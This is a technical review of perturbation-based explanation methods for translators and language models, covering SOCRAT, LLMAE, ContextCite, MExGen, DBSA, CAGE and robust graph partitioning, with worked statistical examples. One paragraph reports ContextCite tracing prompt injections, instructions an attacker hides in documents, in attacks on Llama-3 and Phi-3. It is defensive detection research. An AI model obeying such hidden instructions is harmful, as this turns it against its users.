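Each increase in the DAAE's code size improved both reconstruction and explanations, though most of the gain came before size 96. The VAE reconstructed texts poorly at every size, and its explanations were always worse than those from the smallest DAAE. A larger code did not help the VAE, which is consistent with its decoder making little use of the code.

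In one example, for the review "stay the hell away from this book", the DAAE generated texts such as "stay the hell away for this book" and "enjoy the movie away from this book". The VAE generated "where s roy with the rest?", which shares only the word "the" with the review, and "where is jamie lee s a?", which shares no words with it. A surrogate fitted to texts like the VAE's has almost no information about what "hell" or "away" contributed to the prediction.

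Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, report the comparison again with standard deviations. The averages are identical to those from 2023, so this is not an independent replication. The standard deviations are around 0.3 for both autoencoders, so explanation quality varies greatly from review to review, even with the best DAAE.

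The comparison between DAAEs of different sizes is the better evidence that reconstruction matters, since they share a training objective. The gap between the DAAE and the VAE is harder to interpret because the two differ in both reconstruction and locality. Cai and colleagues (2024) suggest that the arrangement of the latent space may be a cause, and add that such problems are hard to prevent or fix because neural generators are opaque. The gap also doesn't show that VAEs are unsuitable in general. A lower KL weight might have helped, since it greatly improved reconstruction for Shen and colleagues. SOCRAT's VAE, which used a long annealing schedule, clearly preserved more of its inputs than this one did.

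### Autoencoders built from language models

Reconstruction has improved greatly since these experiments. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) converts a small pretrained language model into an autoencoder called LLMAE. LLMAE appends 256 special tokens to the text and uses the vectors computed for them at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model as the latent code. The earlier layers act as the encoder and the later ones as the decoder, which has no other access to the input. In the version based on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a code contains 229,376 numbers, compared with 400 in SOCRAT.

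The Qwen version of LLMAE reproduced 97.4% of news texts of up to 1,024 tokens word for word, and a smaller version based on Google's Gemma 3 reproduced 70.6%. ICAE, an earlier language-model autoencoder with 7.5 billion parameters, reproduced 13.4%. LLMAE's errors were not concentrated in names or rare words. On the longer news texts, it got 0.57% of rare words and 0.29% of common words wrong. It would therefore usually reproduce a word like "Ljubljana" correctly, which removes the main cause of one-row coefficients.

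Reconstruction quality for a text of a given length depends on the size of the code. Before adding any penalty on the codes, Pathak and colleagues varied the number of special tokens in the Gemma version and measured BLEU separately for short and long inputs.

| Special tokens | Up to 1,000 characters | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 3,000–4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.573 | 0.298 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
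| 256 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.937 |
| 1,024 | 0.677 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

With 64 tokens, the decoder kept the topic and structure of a document but replaced words throughout, including names. With 1,024, it reconstructed long texts almost perfectly but failed on many short ones. Of the 126 shortest inputs, 37 scored below 0.5, and in 30 of those the decoder kept producing meaningless filler after the end of the text. The largest code is therefore the best for long documents but would be a poor choice for explaining the translation of single sentences.

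A code that determines the text so precisely allows little variation in decoding. In a test with image captions, Pathak and colleagues decoded the same code five times with random word choice, and the results differed from each other in fewer than 2% of their words on average. Random decoding therefore cannot supply the alternatives that SOCRAT needs, which would have to come from changes to the code.

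LLMAE has a KL penalty with the same Gaussian formula as a VAE's, but it computes the mean and spread of each dimension over a batch of texts, whereas a VAE has a separate mean and spread for every text. LLMAE's penalty therefore shapes the codes as a group, like the AAE's discriminator. An explainer would have to choose how much noise to add, as with SONAR, the autoencoder in SPARTA. By the reasoning of Shen and colleagues, a constraint on the group doesn't by itself bring similar texts together. The pretrained model may still bring them together to some extent, and in the Gemma version the training also adds a little noise to the codes.

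The penalty does not have to harm reconstruction. In the Gemma version, it cut the share of exactly reproduced texts from 53.6% to 29.8%, but Pathak and colleagues then raised the share to 70.6% by adding a small network to adjust the codes. In the Qwen version, exact reproduction improved slightly at each stage.

Their noise tests suggest that the resulting latent space is robust, whereas an explainer needs noise to produce varied text that stays close to the original. In the final Qwen version, the codes have a standard deviation of about 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every number in them left the wording of the decoded text 99.9% similar to the original. Similarity fell to 85% at 1.5 and 26% at 2. An explainer would therefore get mostly duplicates over a wide range of noise levels, after which a little more noise would quickly erase the original text. The useful setting,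 if there is one, is probably near 1.5, but the similarity score can't be used to tell whether the changed words are sensible alternatives or garbled text.

Pathak and colleagues also decoded the midpoint between the codes of two texts. In one example, the first text described a tired tabby cat beside a cup of tea and a novel, and the second described a tired golden retriever beside a cup of coffee and a newspaper. Their midpoint described a "tired golden cat" with coffee and a novel. SOCRAT could use this kind of recombination because it exchanges a few words and keeps the sentence intact, but the two originals were nearly identical. The midpoint between two opposing arguments about bike lanes contained the claim that "safer roads slow emergency injuries", and the midpoint between unrelated texts was largely incoherent.

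These failures show that near-perfect reconstruction does not guarantee a smooth latent space. Pathak and colleagues describe a basic tension between fidelity, shortening the sequence and smoothness, and they built LLMAE to favour fidelity. However, a midpoint is a much larger step than a local explanation requires, so useful variations may still exist close to a code.

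## Estimating which input tokens affect which output tokens

After the black box translates every altered sentence, SOCRAT encodes each altered sentence and its translation as vectors of zeros and ones. The presence vector $\phi(\tilde x)$ records which original input tokens remain in the altered sentence $\tilde x$, and a second vector records which original output tokens remain in its translation.

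For each original output token $y_j$, *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* fits a logistic regression to these records:

$$P(y_j \in \tilde y \mid \tilde x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_j\cdot\phi(\tilde x)}}.$$

The vector $\theta_j$ contains one dependence coefficient for each input token. Each coefficient is how much the presence of its input token adds to the log-odds of the output token, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the output token appears. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 2.2 to 90%, and −2.2 to 10%.

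Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered a simpler approach, which was to count how often each input token occurs with each output token and test each pair for association. They preferred the regression because it takes all the input tokens into account at once, which matters when two words tend to disappear together.

### The prior and the uncertainty estimates

Ordinary logistic regression fails when an output token appears every time a particular input token does, which often happens in translation. Suppose "danseuse" appears in every translation of a sentence that contains "dancer". Increasing the coefficient for "dancer" always improves the fit slightly on those sentences and does not affect the others, so the best-fitting value is infinite.

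SOCRAT avoids this with a Bayesian version of the regression. It first assumes that each coefficient comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean *m* and precision *h* (the inverse of the variance), with the same positive *m* and *h* for every pair of tokens. The data then shift and narrow this distribution. A Gaussian approximation to the logarithm of the logistic function keeps the updated distribution Gaussian, so every coefficient has an estimate and a standard error. The standard error is large for a token that almost always or almost never survives.

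The prior keeps the coefficients finite, but when an input token perfectly predicts an output token, it also partly determines the coefficient's size. If "danseuse" and "charmante" both appear in the output whenever "dancer" is in the input, the difference between a coefficient of 4 and one of 5 may reflect only the number of samples.

### A worked example

Suppose the autoencoder produces 100 altered sentences, and we want to know whether an output token depends on input token A, input token B or both.

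| Input tokens kept | Samples | Output token appears |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 54 |
| A only | 10 | 9 |
| B only | 10 | 1 |
| Neither | 20 | 2 |

B is associated with the output token only because B usually remains in the input when A does. The output token appears in 55 of the 70 samples with B (79%) and in 11 of the 30 without it (37%). But whether or not B is present, the output token appears in 90% of the samples with A and 10% of those without A.

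A logistic regression reproduces all four rates if it includes an intercept, a constant added to the log-odds of every sample. The intercept is the log-odds when neither token is present, ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. Adding A raises the log-odds to +2.20, so its coefficient is 4.39. The coefficient of B is 0.

The standard errors depend on how often A and B change separately. Each sample contributes *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.09 units of information, or 9 in total. Each token is present in 70% of samples, which gives a variance of 0.21. They are present together in 60%, which gives a covariance of 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11. For either coefficient,

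$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{9\,(0.21^2-0.11^2)}}\approx 0.85.$$

If the two tokens had survived independently, the standard error would have been 0.73. The 95% interval for B runs from about −1.7 to +1.7, so B could multiply or divide the odds by five. The data clearly show that A matters but don't rule out an effect of B, because only 20 of the 100 samples contain one token without the other.

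The published formula has no intercept, so a sentence that keeps none of the original tokens gets a probability of 0.5, whatever the coefficients. In the example, 20 samples keep neither token and the true rate is 10%, which the formula cannot fit. Without an intercept and ignoring the prior, the estimates become 3.62 for A and −1.56 for B. B's coefficient is about two standard errors below zero, so B seems to suppress the output token, but the coefficient is negative because it has to account for the low rate in the B-only samples. The error may be smaller in real sentences, since a token that survives in nearly every sample, such as the full stop, can act as an intercept. Adding an explicit intercept when reimplementing the method would avoid the problem.

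The prior can also mislead. With an intercept and a prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for both coefficients, the estimates are about 3.2 for A and 0.7 for B. The data contain no sign that B has an effect, so the 0.7 comes entirely from the prior. More samples would reduce it, especially samples that change A and B separately.

### When a coefficient measures an effect

SOCRAT gets its evidence by changing the input, so if a deterministic translator that handles each query separately gives different outputs for two sentences, some difference between the sentences must be responsible. It is harder to tell which words caused the change.

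One step in the latent space often changes several words. For example, if an autoencoder has learned that texts describe dancers as charming and doctors as experienced, codes that decode to "doctor" also tend to decode to "experienced". The regression can only separate the effects of "dancer" and "charming" using samples that change one word and keep the other. Without such samples, the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. The prior treats both words alike and divides the sum equally, so the regression can attribute half the effect to an irrelevant word.

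The presence vector also omits anything the decoder adds. "The dancer is not charming" keeps all four original words, so it has the same presence vector as the original. "The dancer is lovely" and "The dancer is famous" share a vector, even if the translator writes "danseuse" for one and "danseur" for the other. In that case, the coefficient for "charming" depends on how often the autoencoder proposes each adjective, so a different autoencoder could give a different coefficient for the same translator. The vector also ignores word order, which the perturbations can change.

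SOCRAT treats an output token as absent when a synonym replaces it. If changing "is" to "looks" in the input makes the translator output "ravissante" instead of "charmante", the regression will link "is" to "charmante". The link is real, but it reflects word choice rather than meaning, and a reader can't tell that from the coefficient alone.

Finally, the model assumes that effects add on the log-odds scale, so it has no term for words that matter only in combination.

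SOCRAT's coefficients are associations under one autoencoder's sampling, adjusted for the other original words. They approximate causal effects when enough samples change each word separately and the added words are unrelated to which original words disappear. The causal reading would be much safer if SOCRAT instead decided whether to replace each word by a separate coin flip and drew the substitutes at random from a fixed list. The samples with and without "charming" would then differ systematically only in that word, and the difference in how often "danseuse" appeared would estimate the average effect of replacing it.

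If the regression links "charming" to "danseuse", a follow-up test needs only ten more translations, which keep "The dancer is" fixed and vary the adjective. Comparing the nouns in these translations tests that one link under controlled conditions, and the regression has already narrowed down which links are worth testing.

### Random deletion in ContextCite

Several newer methods for language models alter the prompt directly, without an autoencoder, which makes proper randomisation easy. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) randomly deletes parts of the documents that a model uses to answer a question. These parts are usually whole sentences, and a separate coin flip decides whether each one stays. The method then calculates the probability *p* that the model assigns to its original statement given only the remaining sentences, so the model doesn't have to write a new answer.

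ContextCite converts each probability to log-odds and fits a linear surrogate with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-b-w\cdot v_i\right)^2+\lambda\sum_k |w_k|.$$

Here *n* is the number of altered prompts, $v_i$ is the presence vector for sentences in the *i*-th altered prompt, *b* is an intercept, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty that removes small weights. SOCRAT also models log-odds, but it uses only whether a word appeared. ContextCite can detect a fall in probability from 99% to 60% even if the model would probably have written the same statement both times. But ContextCite requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

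With enough samples and no penalty, the coin flips make each weight equal to the average log-odds when its sentence is present minus the average when it is absent. This holds even if the effects of different sentences do not add. However, the averages cover all possible subsets of the documents' sentences, and a typical subset is missing about half of them. ContextCite therefore measures influence over a much wider range of inputs than LIME or SOCRAT, which aim to stay near the original.

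Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 altered prompts were often enough, including in an example with 98 sentences. LASSO can estimate 98 weights from 32 observations, which ordinary regression cannot, when only a few sentences matter, because deleting sentences independently keeps the columns of the data from resembling each other. In theory, the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total.

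The experiments tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summaries, with the models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the log-probability of the original statement. The other checked whether the scores correctly ranked new random deletions by their effect. With 32 prompts, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, textual similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention-based scores came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi-3.

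ContextCite can also find a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in a document. It ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini the rates were lower, at 90% for 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for 22 attacks made by an optimisation program. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a lake, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire instead of to the injected text. The model refused even without the injection, so the explanation was probably right.

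When Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted individual words instead of sentences, the scores predicted the effects of new deletions less well, although they still matched or beat those of the other methods. They suggest that this is because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, and because a statement may depend on many words, which weakens the assumption that few inputs matter. Both problems apply to SOCRAT, which works with words.

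Deleting a sentence can also change what another one means. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, one sentence places John in Boston, the next places Charlie in New York, and a third says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John, so the weight for Charlie's sentence includes the effect of changing who visits San Francisco.

### Scoring rewritten answers in MExGen

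When an interface returns only text, the explainer needs another way to turn an answer into a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that does this a scalarizer. Their framework, MExGen, has the model write a new answer to each altered input and measures how similar it is to the original answer. They tried several measures:

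- the similarity between numerical representations (embeddings) of the two complete answers;
- BERTScore, which matches the words of the two answers according to their meaning in context;
- BARTScore, the probability that a separate language model would produce the original answer from the new one;
- the probability, according to a separate model, that one answer logically follows from the other.

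A good similarity measure gives a high score to a paraphrase, which SOCRAT would record as several missing words. But MExGen produces one score for the complete answer, so it cannot assign different causes to different output words. Its explanations also depend on the measure. For news summaries, the importance rankings from BERTScore and from a measure very similar to BARTScore had an average rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using the average log-probability of the original answer when the model's probabilities are available, because explanations based on it did well on all three of their evaluation measures.

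Explaining a long input word by word takes many queries, so MExGen starts with sentences and divides only the most important ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues split up to three sentences into phrases for summaries, and one sentence into words for question answering. C-LIME, their version of LIME, uses ten altered inputs per unit, where a unit is a sentence, phrase or word. For an article of 30 sentences with 20 words each, it would need 6,000 queries to score every word but only 300 to score every sentence. Splitting three of the sentences into four phrases each would then give 39 units, which need another 390 queries, for a total of 690.

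This saves a lot of computation, but it can miss important words in sentences that scored low at first. For example, two sentences might contain the same fact, so deleting either one alone changes little. C-LIME usually alters at most three units at once, so it would sometimes delete both, but only a small share of the samples would show the effect.

MExGen can also remove one unit at a time, or use L-SHAP, which scores a unit by removing it along with up to two of its near neighbours. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these options with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in a popular explanation library. They removed the words that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the answer changed. A larger change means that the method found more influential words.

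| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

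Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that C-LIME consistently outperformed the other methods, but L-SHAP beat it on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries from DistilBart. Removing one unit at a time did surprisingly well, coming within 0.6 points of C-LIME in two of the five rows of results. It needs only one query per unit, a tenth as many as C-LIME. It seems a reasonable choice when queries are limited, although it can't detect the influence of a fact that the text repeats.

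They also showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners. With C-LIME, 55% thought the BERTScore explanations reflected how the model had produced its summary, compared with 35% for the log-probability explanations. With L-SHAP, the figures were 60% and 34%. The participants showed no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, even though C-LIME had clearly done better for the same model in the automated test. The automated test is the better guide to faithfulness, because a person looking at highlighted text cannot see what the model would have done with a different input.

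### Comparing distributions of answers

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* deals with the random variation in a chatbot's answers by comparing sets of answers. The method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), replaces one token with a close neighbour, meaning a token with a similar embedding. It collects many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one, turns all of them into embeddings, and calculates the energy distance between the two sets:

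$$E = 2\,\bar d(Y,Y')-\bar d(Y,Y)-\bar d(Y',Y').$$

*Y* and *Y′* are the two sets of answers, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between an answer from one set and an answer from the other. The last two terms subtract the variation within each set. Suppose that, on average, answers to the same prompt are 0.20 apart and answers to the original and altered prompts are 0.23 apart. Then *E* is 2 × 0.23 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.06. It would be 0 if the replacement had no effect. DBSA repeats this for several neighbours of each token and averages the results.

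The quantity averaged in the published formula is described as a similarity, but it must be a distance, because with similarities a larger effect would make the score more negative. The average distance within each set also includes each answer's distance from itself, which is zero. With ten answers per set, this lowers the average from 0.20 to 0.18, so a replacement with no effect would still score 0.04. The scores therefore mean little without DBSA's p-values, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

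DBSA replaces one known token with another and measures how much that replacement changes the answers. It doesn't show what would happen if the token were deleted or if two tokens changed together. It also requires a lot of computation. With 100 tokens, three neighbours per token and 20 answers per prompt, DBSA would need 6,020 answers, including those to the original prompt.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar give examples but do not test their scores against known answers. In a legal prompt, words such as "agreement" and "California" had large effects, which seems sensible but does not show that the scores are accurate. In a medical prompt, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect.

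Rauba and colleagues also compared how seven language models ranked the words of a prompt by their effect on the output. The rank correlations between models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only 0.14. They interpret the low correlations as real differences between the models, but noise could also produce them, since two rankings of words with little or no effect would barely agree even if they came from the same model. Ranking the words twice with one model would help show how much of the disagreement is noise.

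### Influence through earlier generated text

Like the autoencoder's decoder, language models and most neural translators choose each new token partly based on the tokens they have already written. For example, once a translator has written the "la" in "la danseuse est charmante", a feminine noun is likely to follow, whatever the adjective. The input word "charming" could therefore affect "danseuse" directly, or it could affect "la", which then affects "danseuse".

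SOCRAT uses a complete new translation for each perturbed input, so its coefficients combine the direct and indirect effects. MExGen does the same when it compares rewritten answers, and so does DBSA. ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed when it scores a later statement, so it measures only the direct effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide the true source. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth, and a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite might find no source for the age, because the model can calculate it from the previous sentence.

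*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called CAGE (context attribution via graph explanations). CAGE takes any existing method that scores the direct influence of earlier text on later text and applies it to every generated sentence, including both the prompt and the previously generated sentences as possible influences. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the scores for each generated sentence so that they add up to 1.

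To find the total influence of a prompt sentence on an output sentence, CAGE multiplies the scores along each path between them and adds up the products. Suppose the sentence about the year of birth gets 0.9 of its influence from the document and 0.1 from the user's question. The sentence about the age gets 0.8 from the sentence before it and 0.2 from the question. The document has no direct influence on the sentence about the age, but its total influence is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The question's total influence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

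If the matrix *A* contains all the direct scores, the total scores are

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The term *A*² covers paths through one intermediate sentence, *A*³ covers paths through two, and so on. The sum ends because no sentence can depend on a later one. Walker and Ewetz also print a formula for a single output token that, taken literally, stops at *A*², but a long chain of reasoning requires the full sum.

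Rescaling keeps the totals stable, but because every path ends in the prompt, the prompt sentences always receive a total of 1 for each generated sentence. Even if the model answers from knowledge it acquired in training, CAGE will attribute the whole answer to the prompt, whereas ContextCite can give every source a score near zero. Setting negative scores to zero also hides which sentences made the output less likely.

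Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. One test used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the original ones. They measured coverage, the fraction of original sentences whose score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. The table shows the results averaged over the four models.

| Base method | Direct influence only | With CAGE |
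|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.356 | 0.388 |
| Context length probing | 0.411 | 0.472 |
| ReAGent | 0.252 | 0.451 |
| Sentence perturbation | 0.230 | 0.431 |

The first two methods use the model's gradients, and the other three alter the input. CAGE improved the results for 17 of the 20 combinations of model and method, and the average improvement over all 20 was 40%. Most of the gain came from ReAGent and sentence perturbation, which performed worst without CAGE. The measure may also favour CAGE, because methods do better on it when their attribution scores are spread evenly over the original sentences, and following indirect paths tends to spread them.

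The deletion tests do not have this bias. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of score and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across the arithmetic problems and two other datasets. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the others, though some differences were tiny.

Rescaling seems to be important to these results. In a smaller test with sentence perturbation on Qwen 3 8B, CAGE lowered the deletion score from 0.241 to 0.186, where lower is better. With negative scores still removed but no rescaling, the score was 0.212. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with surrogate methods such as ContextCite, so it is unclear which would better identify the sources of a long chain of reasoning.

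## Grouping related input and output tokens

SOCRAT arranges the dependence coefficients in a bipartite graph, with input tokens as one set of nodes and output tokens as the other. Each edge connects an input token *i* to an output token *j*, and the coefficient $\theta_{ij}$ is its weight. Almost every pair has a non-zero coefficient, so the full graph of a long sentence is unreadable.

*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* therefore divides the tokens into *K* groups, with every token in exactly one group. The explanation keeps the edges inside the groups and omits, or cuts, the edges between them. The best partition is the one that omits the least weight:

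$$\min \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\theta_{ij}\,y_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if tokens *i* and *j* are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same one.

### Why the groups need size limits

If groups could be empty, the best partition would always put every token in one group, because that cuts no edges. Even when every group must contain a token, minimising the cut favours one very large group and several tiny ones, unless the real dependencies are strong enough to outweigh this. For example, if each of ten input tokens is connected to each of ten output tokens by an edge of weight 1, dividing them into two groups with five inputs and five outputs each cuts 50 edges, but separating one input and one output from the rest cuts only 18.

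SOCRAT sets a minimum and maximum number of input tokens and of output tokens for each group. If both minimums are one, even an input word that had no effect on the translation has to share a group with some output word. A low maximum can split a phrase across groups. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't report the limits they used.

### Allowing for uncertain edges

SOCRAT accounts for uncertainty in the coefficients with a robust form of graph partitioning that Fan, Zheng and Pardalos published in 2012. *Robust Optimization of Graph Partitioning and Critical Node Detection in Analyzing Networks* (Fan and Pardalos, 2010) had already described the approach for networks whose connections change over time, such as social networks.

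Each edge now has an interval, $\theta_{ij}\pm\hat\theta_{ij}$, in place of a single weight. The method looks for the partition with the smallest cut in a bad case, where some of the edges it cuts turn out to be as heavy as their intervals allow:

$$\min\;\left[\sum_{i,j}\theta_{ij}\,y_{ij}\;+\max_{S\subseteq J,\;|S|\le\Gamma}\;\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\hat\theta_{ij}\,y_{ij}\right].$$

*J* is the set of edges with uncertain weights, and Γ is the number of them that may take their highest value at the same time. At Γ = 0, the method ignores uncertainty. When Γ equals the number of edges in *J*, the method counts every cut edge at the top of its interval, which is very pessimistic because the estimates are unlikely to all be too low at once. Γ can also be a fraction. At Γ = 1.5, one edge may rise to its maximum and another halfway.

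The smallest example has two input tokens, u1 and u2, and two output tokens, v1 and v2. If each group must contain one input token and one output token, there are only two partitions.

| Groups | Edges cut | Estimated cut | Worst case at Γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 with v1, u2 with v2 | u1v2 (1.9 ± 0.1), u2v1 (1.9 ± 1.5) | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| u1 with v2, u2 with v1 | u1v1 (2.0 ± 0.2), u2v2 (2.0 ± 0.2) | 4.0 | 4.2 |

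The ordinary method chooses the first partition because its estimated cut is 3.8, compared with 4.0 for the second. At Γ = 1, the worst case adds 1.5 to the first cut, from the uncertain edge u2v1, but only 0.2 to the second, so the robust method chooses the second partition. The choice already changes at Γ ≈ 0.15 because the two estimated cuts are so close.

The robust choice puts u2 and v1 in the same group, although the true weight of their edge could be as low as 0.4. The method guards against omitting a strong dependence but not against displaying a weak one, so an uncertain edge is more likely to appear in the explanation than an equally heavy edge with a narrow interval. If the errors are independent and symmetric, as Fan and Pardalos assume, the first partition still has the smaller true cut more often than not.

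The opposite adjustment, which counts each edge at the lowest value in its interval, is better for a reader who wants to see only well-supported dependences. The first partition is then the better one, with a cut of 2.2 against 3.6. SOCRAT's version makes more sense when missing a dependence is the more serious error, for example in a search for hidden bias, where a person can check each suspicious link with a few more translations.

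### Solving the partition problem

The formula contains a maximum inside a minimum, which a standard solver can't handle directly. Fan and Pardalos prove that the following problem has the same solution:

$$\min\;\sum_{i,j}\theta_{ij}\,y_{ij}+\Gamma p_0+\sum_{(i,j)\in J}p_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_0+p_{ij}\ge\hat\theta_{ij}\,y_{ij},\;\; p_0,\,p_{ij}\ge 0.$$

The number $p_0$ is a threshold shared by all the edges, and $p_{ij}$ is the amount by which the uncertainty of a cut edge exceeds it. For the first partition in the example, setting $p_0$ to 1.5 covers both cut edges and adds 1.5 to the total, which is again 5.3.

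This is a mixed-integer program because the group memberships and $y_{ij}$ must be 0 or 1, while the *p* values can be any non-negative numbers. With 30 input tokens, 30 output tokens and five groups, it has 300 membership variables and 900 values of $y_{ij}$. Graph partitioning is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

SOCRAT uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Gurobi tracks the objective value of the best partition found so far and a lower bound on the value of any partition, and it stops when the gap between them is small enough. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised the permitted gap from 10⁻¹², which they give as the default, to 10⁻⁴. The solutions barely changed, and the running time fell by orders of magnitude. They also set a two-minute time limit, which no experiment reached. The larger gap is harmless because the coefficients are far less precise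 than one part in ten thousand.

Fan and Pardalos also show how to avoid the extra variables by solving a series of ordinary partitioning problems with adjusted weights and keeping the best result. The number of problems is one more than the number of uncertain edges. In their experiments, this was much faster than solving the combined problem with CPLEX. The two-by-two example needs five such problems, whose best values are 4.4, 4.3, 4.2, 4.2 and 5.3, so the minimum is again 4.2.

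The partitioning formulation assumes that no interval extends below zero, but a coefficient in SOCRAT can be negative. The published constraints force $y_{ij}$ to be 1 when two tokens are in different groups, but they don't force it to be 0 when the tokens are together. This does not matter with positive weights, because the minimisation sets $y_{ij}$ to 0 whenever it can. With a clearly negative weight, the minimisation sets $y_{ij}$ to 1 wherever the tokens are, so the edge has no effect on the grouping. The objective would then not favour grouping an input word with an output word it strongly suppresses. Using the absolute value of each coefficient would fix this, since suppressing a word is also a way of affecting it.

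The two descriptions of the method also differ on the range of Γ. Fan and Pardalos let it go up to the number of uncertain edges, whereas the SOCRAT paper gives the number of tokens as the maximum. For two 30-word sentences, these limits are 900 and 60. The paper doesn't report the value SOCRAT used, so it is hard to know how much the edge uncertainty influenced the published explanations.

### Ranking the groups

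A long sentence may have more groups than a reader wants to see. SOCRAT scores each group by the weight of the edges that connect it to the rest of the graph, with a minus sign:

$$\text{importance}(\text{group})=-\sum_{\text{cut edges of the group}}\theta_{ij}.$$

A group with weak connections to the rest has a score near zero. It comes first because showing it alone omits little of what matters to its tokens.

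The paper's section on translation appears to contradict this. It describes the group with the highest cut value as the most relevant, but under the formula that group should be the least relevant. The two statements agree only if "cut value" there means the score with its minus sign, which is probably what Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola meant, since their algorithm and their explanation of the formula both favour low cuts.

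A self-contained group can rank highly without being important. Suppose one group has internal edges with a total weight of 10 and cut edges with a total weight of 2, while another has 0.1 of each. The second group ranks higher, although its tokens hardly depend on anything. A full stop that the translator always copies might also rank first. When there are only two groups, they always tie because every cut edge belongs to both. Dividing a group's internal weight by the total weight of all its edges would give a more useful ranking. In the example, the first group would score 0.83 and the second 0.5.

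### Co-clustering and biclustering

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared the robust method with two older ones, Dhillon's co-clustering from 2001 and Kluger and colleagues' biclustering from 2003. Dhillon designed his to group documents with the words they contain, and Kluger's team developed theirs to group genes with experimental conditions. Both take the grid of coefficients, which has a row for each input token and a column for each output token, and use its main patterns of variation (the leading singular vectors) to decide which rows and columns belong together.

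Co-clustering assigns each row and column to one group, so that sorting the grid by group puts the large coefficients in blocks along the diagonal. Biclustering groups the rows and columns separately to find a checkerboard pattern, in which any group of rows can have a strong or weak connection to any group of columns. This can represent an input phrase that affects two output phrases, which co-clustering can't.

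Both methods are quick and available in free software. Co-clustering also adjusts for the total weight of each row and column, so splitting off a weakly connected token improves its objective less, and it does not need explicit size limits. But neither method uses the standard errors, so a coefficient of 1.9 ± 1.5 counts as much as one of 1.9 ± 0.1. The SOCRAT paper used co-clustering to group a translator's attention weights, which is reasonable because attention weights are exact values. The pronunciation experiment compares all three methods on SOCRAT's coefficients.

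### Choosing *K*, and what separate groups hide

The cut can't be used to choose *K*. When all the weights are positive, merging two groups never increases the cut, so the smallest cut always comes from the fewest groups that the size limits allow. Fan and Pardalos write that the number of groups and their sizes come from experience or direct observation. That works for a social network with known factions, but a translated sentence often has no obvious number of parts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no rule for choosing *K*, although they show the word "boolean" and its pronunciation divided with both a small and a large *K*.

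Another option is to limit only the size of each group. *Stochastic graph partitioning* (Nguyen, Minoux and colleagues, 2016) studies a version of the problem that limits the total weight of the points in each group and leaves the number of groups to the optimisation. For an explanation, the limit could be the number of tokens a reader can comfortably take in at once, which is easier to justify than a value of *K*. It would also be sensible to repeat the partition with several limits and new sets of altered sentences, because a group that appears at only one setting is weak evidence that its tokens are related.

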